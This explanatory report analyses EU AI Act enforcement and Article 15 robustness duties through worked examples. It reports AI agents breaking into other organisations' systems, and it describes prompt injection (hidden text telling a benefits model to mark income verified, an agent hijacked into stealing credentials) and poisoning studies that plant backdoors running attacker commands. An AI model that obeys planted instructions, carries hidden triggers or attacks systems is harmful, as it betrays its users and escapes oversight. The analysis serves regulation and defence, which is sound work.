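Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

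### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the company.

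The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

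On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This followed a series of incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A month later, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied (Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*).

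Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, is likely to be disputed. A company whose unreleased model attacked someone during a test could rely on that exemption. Signatories of the Code accept that they should manage systemic risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the law.

The incidents also do not fit the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 well, because that duty protects the model from attackers and in these incidents the model carried out the attacks. The duty to mitigate systemic risks fits better, because the Code treats large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as systemic risks that every provider must assess.

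Staffing may limit how well the AI Office can enforce these duties. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for all supervision of general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but gives no number, and the model-evaluation capacity promised in the Commission's 2026 Action Plan is not due until 2027.

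### A model inside a high-risk system

The company that sells the emergency software is responsible under Article 15 for the whole system, including errors from the rented model. The model's developer remains responsible for the model under Article 55.

| Event | AI developer | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Should have prevented it; reports it within five days under the Code | Prepares for attacks that the thief can practise on the copy |
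| Someone poisons the training data | Checks the data for tampering under the Code | Tests the model for hidden triggers, where appropriate |
| A text message to the emergency number contains hidden instructions | Has to act only if a systemic risk is involved | Must stop the message from changing the ranking |
| The model goes offline | No duty under Article 55 | Needs a fallback |
| The developer releases a new version | Reassesses systemic risks if capabilities change materially | Tests whether the rankings have changed |

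The outage shows how much Article 55 leaves to the software company. A model that is available 99.9% of the time is offline for almost nine hours a year. If the ambulance service gets 2,000 calls a day, about 730 a year will arrive during those hours. The company could fall back on fixed rules that put callers with chest pain or breathing problems first. A second rented model would also help with outages, but less with wrong rankings, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

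Fine-tuning the model on old emergency calls would not normally make the software company responsible for the model under Article 55. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Two authorities may investigate the same failure. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the software built on it because a different company made that software. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, so the software company can complain if the model's developer withholds information.

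### What suppliers must hand over

The software company cannot meet Article 15 without information from the developer. Article 53, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, already requires the developer to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its input formats and the origin of its training data, but not error rates or security test results.

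Article 25 goes further, but it will apply only when the high-risk rules do, from December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus rewrote two of the article's paragraphs. Its effect depends on whether the supplier sold a finished AI system or only a model.

**Paragraph 2 covers finished systems.** Suppose the software company had bought a general office chatbot and turned it into a tool for ranking emergency calls. The company would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker would have to cooperate with it. Under the European Union's amended text, this cooperation includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. For example, the maker might have to disclose that the chatbot often misses negation in long transcripts and reads "no longer breathing" as "breathing".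 But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified, perhaps in a single sentence in the terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

**Paragraph 4 covers models and other components.** The Omnibus added AI models to it by name. The developer and the software company must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply fully with the Act. The paragraph has no opt-out, but it doesn't specify what the developer must disclose. The software company can make a good case for being told about failure modes, because Article 13 requires the company's own instructions to describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or robustness.

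The terms a small company gets will depend on its bargaining power, since large developers mostly sell on standard terms and can invoke trade secrets. For emergency software, a useful agreement would include advance notice of new model versions, continued access to the old version during testing, and a prompt warning if someone steals or tampers with the model. The warning is important because Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents to authorities, but not to its customers.

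Free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt from the written agreement. A company that downloads a general-purpose model from a public website may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with. The licence might serve as one, though most open-source licences disclaim all responsibility and include no promise of help. A company that cannot get the information it needs would have to find the model's failure modes through its own tests or choose another model.

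## Where lawyers find the requirements vague

Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to any system before December 2027, so no court has had reason to interpret it. Legal scholars already disagree about what several of its main terms mean.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) offer one of the most detailed readings in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They use doctrinal analysis, interpreting the Act in the light of its recitals, its drafting history and related EU laws, and then compare its legal terms with those of machine learning research. This method can show that a phrase has two defensible meanings, and which fits the rest of the law better. It cannot predict how a court will rule or measure how much trouble the phrase causes companies, and they acknowledge that they have no empirical data. Later papers have much the same limits.

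Suppose a city uses an AI system to assess applications for housing benefit. Applicants upload payslips and tenancy agreements, a language model extracts the figures, a second model estimates whether the applicant qualifies, and a caseworker signs the decision. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

### What level is "appropriate", and who decides

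Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues treat the first phrase as a general principle and the second as its specification, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. Cybersecurity measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest the difference may be because providers have more control over faults than over attackers.

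On the competing reading, "appropriate" limits "as possible". Article 9 supports this because it permits some remaining risk and allows providers to balance the requirements against each other. If the benefits system misreads 2% of badly lit payslip photos, having two people check every photo could remove nearly all of these errors but would cost more than the software. The strict reading requires the provider to explain why such checks are impossible, while the competing reading requires it to show that 2% is acceptable, given that a caseworker also sees the photo. Nolte and colleagues soften their position by adding that providers must balance robustness with the other requirements, so the two readings may lead to similar results.

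Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that how accurate an AI system must be is not a purely technical question. Combining legal and technical analysis, they identify four choices that involve values as well as statistics: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the threshold. They use skin cancer detection as their example and open with an app that claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well.

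The same problem arises with two possible versions of the benefits system, tested on 1,000 applications of which 800 are eligible:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants wrongly rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Ineligible applicants wrongly approved | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Version B leaves four times as many eligible households without help, while version A costs the city more. The accuracy figure weights both errors equally, which is a value judgement. The threshold raises other questions, such as whether the system should match the average caseworker or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the answer depends on the system's role, because a system that replaces an expert may need to outperform the expert, while one that adds an extra check may not.

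In practice, the provider has to decide first what counts as appropriate robustness or acceptable risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a list of questions for makers of recruitment software, including which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. The draft risk-management standard, prEN 18228, also leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's published contents list puts the policy for setting them under the responsibilities of the provider's management. A national authority can reject the provider's decisions after the system goes on sale, and the final decision rests with the courts.

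### What "consistently" means for a system that changes

High-risk systems must perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues point to a measure from machine learning, the variance of a metric over time. Low variance could count as consistent performance, though they add that how much variance is acceptable depends on the context.

Taken alone, this measure penalises improvement. Suppose one version of the benefits system reads 90% of payslips correctly in every quarter, while another starts at 90% and reaches 92%, 94% and 96% as the provider retrains it. The first has a standard deviation of zero and the second about 2.2 percentage points, although the second is never less accurate. It would be more sensible to read the Act as requiring that performance not fall below the level the provider has declared. That reading would serve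 the Act's protective purpose, but it is not explicit in the text.

The meaning of "lifecycle" is also uncertain, because Article 12 uses "lifetime" for what may be the same period. A lifecycle could include design and decommissioning as well as operation. Article 2(8) generally exempts development and testing before sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The provider therefore probably has to plan for consistency during design but does not have to achieve it yet.

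Some tasks have no correct answer from which to calculate a variance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the Act handles AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. If a city used such a system to rank 500 families for 50 flats, the provider could measure repeatability by checking whether each family got the same rank twice, but consistent rankings could still be bad ones. The planned European standards on accuracy and robustness might resolve this problem.

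### When nobody knows the cause of an error

Nolte and colleagues accept that Article 15 of the AI Act separates accidental faults from deliberate attacks, but call the split artificial. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which governs cybersecurity certificates, covers both accidental and deliberate threats. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, such a certificate can count as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, even though the two laws have different concepts of cybersecurity.

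Some of the confusion comes from the drafting history. The 2019 ethics guidelines treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, and the Commission separated the two in its 2021 proposal. Recital 27 still uses the older meaning. *Regulating AI Agents* also uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when "users or third parties" deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. This matches usage in machine learning but is hard to reconcile with the separate paragraphs on faults and attacks.

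A smudge on a payslip might make an AI system read €1,900 as €1,000, so that the applicant receives too much money. The smudge may come from a dirty scanner or from an applicant who worked out where to put it. An authority may not need to know which, because the system should withstand both. The cause matters more for how much resilience the Act requires and which evidence counts. For example, a cybersecurity certificate would help the provider only if the smudge was deliberate.

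Which paragraph applies may also affect the kind of measure required. Paragraph 4 calls for technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. An example of an organisational measure is a rule that caseworkers phone the employer when an applicant's income suddenly halves. JTC 21 seems to favour the broader view, since the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 has criteria for judging "technical or organizational" solutions, according to DIN. The safest course for the provider is to test both randomly placed smudges and smudges placed by a search program, and to apply the stricter level to both.

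### A weak model inside a strong system

Article 15 applies to systems, while most research on robustness concerns models. The Joint Research Centre concluded in 2023 that safeguards outside a model can sometimes make up for its weaknesses. On the most lenient version of that view, only the system's final result counts. Nolte and colleagues argue instead that the provider must assess each component and derive the system's overall performance from the results. They rely partly on paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately.

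In the benefits system, the language model misreads the income on 4% of applications. A second program compares each figure with tax records and catches 95% of the errors it can check. Multiplying the two gives a remaining error rate of 0.2%, which looks reassuring. But a tenth of the applicants are self-employed and have no current tax record. The model misreads 13% of their documents, compared with 3% for everyone else. The real rate is:

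0.9 × 3% × 0.05 + 0.1 × 13% ≈ 1.4%

This is seven times the first estimate, and nearly all the remaining errors affect one group. A test of the whole system could miss this if the sample contained few self-employed people. Assessing the components would show where the model is weak and what the safeguard does not cover. The component reading is therefore better, and it does not require the model to be strong by itself. The separate subclauses in prEN 18282 on testing the model and on "composite" testing also support this reading (CEN-CENELEC).

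### Model flaws

According to Nolte and colleagues, the last item in the Act's list of threats, "model flaws", has no established counterpart in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake, but the other threats in the list mostly exploit a model that works as its developers intended. Nolte and colleagues therefore interpret the term as flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which sorts the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 by type, similarly lists "exploitation of model flaws" as a separate source of risk. This method produces a useful checklist but does not settle what the term means.

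A broader reading would cover any defect in a model, whether or not anyone can exploit it. The inconsistent definition in the draft cybersecurity standard supports both readings.

Suppose the language model reads "1.200", the German way of writing 1,200, as 1.2. Applicants can exploit this error to appear poorer, so it is a flaw under either interpretation of paragraph 5. If the model instead reads the figure as 12,000, eligible people lose their benefit and no applicant has a reason to exploit the error. Only the broader interpretation brings this second error under paragraph 5. The provider still has to deal with it under the accuracy and robustness requirements, so the dispute mainly affects which evidence and which standard apply.

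Nolte and colleagues also propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when a program without AI, such as a set of fixed rules, replaced the model. This test works well for poisoned training data, which fixed rules don't have, but less well for the misread number, since a badly written rule could make the same mistake.

### Users who manipulate the system

Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". Scholars have paid little attention to whether that term covers someone with a valid login, such as a caseworker who adds a note to a cousin's file that makes the language model treat the cousin's income as zero.

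On one reading, paragraph 5 depends on the person's status, so it does not apply to the caseworker, who works for the city and has permission to use the system. On another, it depends on the act, and the caseworker may process applications but has no permission to change how the system reads them. The term "third party" counts against the second reading, though perhaps not decisively, because the city's staff are outsiders to the provider, even if not to the city.

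The recital on cybersecurity, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties". A dishonest caseworker would be malicious but not necessarily a third party. Nolte and colleagues attribute the recital's phrase to Article 15(5) itself, which makes the article seem to depend more on bad intentions than it does. They also associate jailbreaks with cybersecurity, which fits the reading based on the act performed, since ordinary users can carry out jailbreaks.

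An applicant who manipulates the system is an easier case. Applicants are outsiders to both the city and the provider, and their permission to upload a payslip does not let them alter the assessment.

Even if Article 15(5) does not cover the caseworker, Article 9 requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the draft risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC specify that such misuse can be intentional and includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user. The provider should therefore expect some caseworkers to cheat, and could require a second signature whenever a note changes the result. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and it doesn't list measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, as Article 15(5) does.

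### Whether prompt injection is on the list

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which matches common weaknesses of language-model applications with legal provisions, assigns prompt injection to Article 15. It stresses that prompt injection "is not a bug". The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can work as an instruction just as the developer's text does. For example, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a tenancy agreement that instructs the model to record the income as verified.

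This creates a legal difficulty because the Act lists inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and a model that follows an instruction is arguably doing what its developers trained it to do. A provider would still have a weak case for ignoring the hidden line, because whether the model made a mistake is better judged by the system's purpose. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which here is to establish the applicant's real income. Nolte and colleagues also regard the list of threats as non-exhaustive, and the general duty in paragraph 5 covers any attempt by an unauthorised third party to alter outputs by exploiting a vulnerability.

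The list fits AI agents less well. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises it for concentrating on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, when a hijacked agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. The paper describes an incident in which attackers hid instructions in a website and got Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. If the benefits system could search files and send emails, a hidden instruction might make it open a neighbour's file, summarise it and send the summary to the applicant, all of which are normal office tasks.

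The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a partial answer. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which maps types of agent onto EU laws and draft standards, it uses the example of an email assistant that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Limiting permissions works unless the task requires sending messages, in which case the city would need another control, such as a caseworker who approves each email.

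### Feedback loops in systems that do not learn

The explicit rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after sale, but a fixed model can also change the data it later receives. If landlords discover that the system approves rents below €900 without further checks, many may start charging €899, and a year later the rents no longer resemble the training data. On a narrow reading of the rule, the provider has no duty concerning this loop. Nolte and colleagues argue that it may still have one under paragraph 1, because the loop can make the system less accurate. But paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of accuracy, while the explicit rule requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk "as far as possible".

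The rule is also narrow because it covers only "possibly biased outputs". *Regulating AI Agents* notes that it leaves out other changes after sale, such as an agent that begins to pursue its goal in unintended ways. The paper also cites research on petrol stations in Germany, where adaptive pricing algorithms learned to collude and raised margins. The general robustness duty might cover such failures, because paragraph 4 mentions interaction with "other systems". On that reading, the provider of the benefits system would have to consider what happens if landlords set their rents with software that reacts to the system's decisions.

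### The case for open wording

The best argument for leaving Article 15 open is that a precise text would be wrong for most products. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual analysis with no new measurements, illustrates this by comparing two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. Researchers tested one network, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each. The other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on images from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Both tests were reasonable, but a law that prescribed either one for both products would have missed the main concern in one of them. Article 15 also has to work for AI systems used in toys, power grids and housing benefit.

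Tamponi and colleagues explain this by breaking robustness into which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about accuracy and argue that uniform thresholds would not work across so many uses.

Open wording can also still apply when technology changes. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a language model, but its phrase about inputs that cause mistakes can cover prompt injection, which a list of approved tests from that year would probably have left out.

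The AI Act's general wording is normal for EU product law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes the Act's duties as outcomes and processes, not "design recipes", so a provider with a better method can use it. A numerical requirement in the Act would bind everyone until lawmakers amended it, even if research showed it was too low.

### Unpredictable liability and private value choices

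This defence is weaker because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, under the Commission's own guide to EU product rules, essential requirements should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without standards. Such precision is feasible for a requirement that a lift must not fall, but much harder for a requirement that an AI system wrongly reject only an "appropriate" share of benefit claims.

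The provider of the benefits system could decide in good faith that an error rate of 1.4% is appropriate, then learn from an investigation that one national authority expected 0.5% while another would have accepted 2%. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which uses facial emotion recognition as its example, describes the same difficulty: without suitable standards, companies lack clear guidance and certification bodies lack objective criteria. Authorities can demand corrections before they impose fines, but by then the provider may have sold the system to dozens of cities.

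Providers can also benefit from vague wording by choosing measurements that make their systems look better. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. For example, poor scans might raise the number of wrongful rejections in version A of the benefits system from 10 to 30 while wrongful approvals stay at 40. Overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 93%, but the system would deny three times as many eligible households their benefit.

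Critics object on democratic grounds that private committees, which don't answer to voters, end up deciding such matters. They also complain about who sits on the committees. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), which analyses how regulators and companies learn under an uncertain law, groups CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as "standardisers" who turn legal provisions into specifications. It includes the Commission's AI Office in that group when the office develops guidelines and codes.

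But the committees may decide less than this objection assumes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the hard value questions to providers, because standard-setters usually avoid such questions. A software company, which is even further from democratic control than the committees, would then decide how many households a city may wrongly turn away. However, the draft risk-management standard does address values, in an annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights (CEN-CENELEC). The annex is not compulsory, but a provider with no other guidance is likely to follow it.

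As a compromise, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a public repository where providers suggest new tests and report their experience. This would make the choice of tests less arbitrary. It would also require committees that are already late with the general standards to write many more, and somebody would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable.

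The need for flexibility justifies leaving numerical thresholds out of Article 15, but not every gap. A definition of "model flaws", or a sentence on whether an authorised user can count as an unauthorised third party, would work for both a toy and a benefits system and would not go out of date with the next generation of models. The Commission could provide both in its planned guidelines on compliance. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that these are to supplement the guidelines on classification.

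## What experiments show about measuring and achieving robustness

Experiments can show whether an AI system reached a given level of accuracy under faults or attacks, but not whether that level is "appropriate", as Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Legal scholars disagree about what "appropriate" means. Measuring accuracy under attack is also difficult, because the same defence can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on who attacks it.

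### Three measurements

Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 X-rays with known answers to test software that looks for fluid in the lungs. Machine-learning researchers have three common measures of the software's robustness. Their use of "robustness" also covers resistance to attackers, which the Act treats as cybersecurity.

**Accuracy under natural shift** is the share of correct answers in a new environment, such as another hospital. Researchers often report the loss:

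loss = accuracy on familiar data − accuracy on new data

If the software gets 920 of 1,000 images right at the hospital that supplied its training data and 850 of 1,000 at the new hospital, its accuracy falls by 7 percentage points. A small drop is not enough by itself, because a model that falls from 60% to 59% loses less but is much less accurate.

**Accuracy under attack** is the share of images that the software still classifies correctly after any change up to a limit *ε*:

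share of images with *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the changed one, *f* the software's answer and *y* the correct answer. Nobody can try every possible change, so testers run strong attacks and count the images that the software still answers correctly. This count is an upper limit on the number of images that would withstand every possible change, because a better attack might fool the software more often.

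**Certified accuracy** is the share of images that the software classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful change up to *ε*. It is a lower limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker, because the proof can fail for an image that is in fact safe. If 700 of the 1,000 images survive the attacks and 550 have a proof, accuracy against the best possible attacker is between 55% and 70%.

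Besides the interval method covered under ISO/IEC 24029, two kinds of proof are common. One uses a limit *K* on how fast the model's score *s* can change as the image changes. If a positive score means "fluid" and a negative one "no fluid", the answer cannot flip within a distance of

*r* = |*s*(*x*)| / *K*

With a score of 0.6 and *K* = 2, the safe distance is 0.3. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a valid *K*, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a *K* of 1,024, which shrinks the safe distance to 0.0006. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by designing a network in which every layer has a limit of 1.

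The other kind adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most frequent answer. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the safe distance as

*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the most frequent and second most frequent answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, *r* is about 0.64. In practice the tester estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

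### Small changes to images

Image classifiers are the best-studied case. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected published results for 186 models trained to resist attack, all tested against the same four attacks.

| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), each colour value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
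| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), each colour value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), each colour value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best model in the first row, out of 98 defended models, classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.3% under attack, even though the pictures were very simple and the attack changed them by only 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

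The LipNeXt network, trained with extra computer-generated images, has a certified accuracy of 81.7% on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. This is higher than the accuracy measured under attack because the proof covers a much smaller change; for the same permitted change, the certified figure should be lower. The proof covers a total change of 36/255, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 produces a total of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 443/255, about 12 times as much. When the LipNeXt limit rises to 108/255, certified accuracy drops to 55.8%. On ImageNet, the largest version reached 57.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

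A robustness figure therefore means little unless the provider also declares the size of the change to the input and how it measured that size. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare accuracy metrics but doesn't mention either detail. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models using three ways of measuring size and found that results under one can hide failures under another. A sticker on an object or a rotated X-ray falls outside the size limits under all three measures.

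### New hospitals, seasons and loads

For most providers, a change of environment is a more common problem than an attack. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image models on X-rays from one American hospital. They then tested the models on a total of 25,554 images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

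The models could still rank patients. Given one patient with a particular finding and one without it, the better model scored the first higher about 82% of the time at Stanford, compared with 86% at the original hospital. In Hanoi the figure rose from 83% to 89%, perhaps because the labels there were more reliable. But a doctor needs a yes or no, which depends on a threshold, and the researchers had set the thresholds at the original hospital. With those thresholds, the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that this model detected fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford, or one case in 121.

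A hospital could probably repair much of this by setting new thresholds on its own images, but only if it knew there was a problem. A provider that declared only the ranking figure would hide the problem. The usual safeguard of showing doctors a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the model's output would not have helped much either. Adding the heatmaps to the model's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

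*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similarly large drop in performance. The best model on one dataset detected 0.1% of cases on another and correctly cleared 99.9% of the images without the finding, about the same as a program that always answers "no". The drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the model, so choosing a better model would not have solved the problem.

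However, some drops in measured performance have causes other than the model. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions, using data from four imaging centres and seven human annotators. A change of annotator accounted for an average loss of 7.4 points and a change of imaging method for 6.5, both with a wide spread. Some of the apparent decline therefore came from people drawing the outlines differently. A gap between hospitals can also reflect a different mix of patients, according to *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), so an authority that relied on the raw gap could reject a sound product. The paper proposes comparing similar patients first.

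Retraining on local data, the obvious remedy, can lower accuracy. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 wildlife cameras through at least six months of changing seasons and animal populations. Without local training, a general species-recognition model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. On 20 cameras for which the researchers report details, simple retraining on all earlier images lowered average accuracy on the following period from 75.8% to 53.2%, partly because some species had hardly appeared yet. A more careful method raised it to 82.2%. Providers whose systems keep learning after sale therefore have good reason to compare each new version with the old one before releasing it.

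A safeguard outside the model can help keep an electricity grid within its limits. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) tested models that calculate how much power each plant should produce on a standard test grid. At power levels above those in training, one neural network's prediction error rose from 0.7% to 78%. Building the grid's physical rules into the training did not prevent such failures. Only two methods kept violations of the grid's limits low, and both corrected the model's answer with a conventional calculation based on the new limits. This supports the advice to put a fixed rule between a grid model and the switches, provided somebody keeps the rule up to date.

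### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every model size tested, to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

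In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed a more harmful result than gibberish. They poisoned 0.1% of the text that three small models first learned from, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. For 92.7% of requests containing the hidden trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. The smallest did so for 13.1%. With a different type of trigger, even the largest reached only 10.5%.

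The largest model sometimes obeyed even when the poisoned share was 0.0005%. That share is about 500,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier experiment. A standard that capped unverified data at a small percentage would therefore give little protection to a provider with a huge training set.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. On general tasks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model of the same size averaged 58.3%. A common defence against poisoning is to compare models trained with and without the suspect data. That comparison would therefore have given the provider no reason to discard the data.

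Inspecting the examples one at a time has limits too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples that failed to plant a hidden behaviour on their own could do so reliably when mixed with clean ones. The provider has to consider the dataset as a whole and restrict what the finished system can do.

### What robustness costs in accuracy and privacy

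Bunzel compared the defended image models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design to estimate how much accuracy on ordinary inputs a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks. The average loss was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test, or 4 to 14 points when the comparison was limited to identical designs. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute whether this loss is unavoidable, and two defended models in Bunzel's comparison slightly beat their undefended counterparts. A provider choosing among existing models will still usually have to accept some loss of accuracy.

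Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take the best defended CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% accuracy normally and 75.3% under attack, and suppose that the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% but fails on every attacked picture. If a share *p* of the pictures comes from an attacker, the two make equally many errors when

5.9 × (1 − *p*) = 75.3 × *p*

which gives a *p* of about 7%. Below that, the defended model makes more mistakes overall. If an error caused by an attacker does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. An experiment can supply the accuracy figures, but the provider has to estimate the frequency of attacks and decide how to weigh the harm.

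Protecting privacy also reduces accuracy. Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of its patients with a certain disease and protects them through differential privacy. For ages between 0 and 100 and a privacy loss of *ε* = 1, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141/*n* years, where *n* is the number of patients. The noise is negligible with 10,000 patients, but with 20 its standard deviation is about seven years, which makes the average nearly useless. Protecting a model's training data is more complicated, but accuracy still tends to fall most for rare cases.

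The noise that protects privacy can also improve security by limiting how much one poisoned record can change a model. This protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. If one record can make a result at most *e*^*ε* times as likely, 250 records can make it up to *e*^(250*ε*) times as likely. To keep 250 poisoned documents within the limit that *ε* = 1 sets for one, the provider would need *ε* = 0.004. In the hospital's calculation, that means 250 times as much noise.

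### Prompt injection

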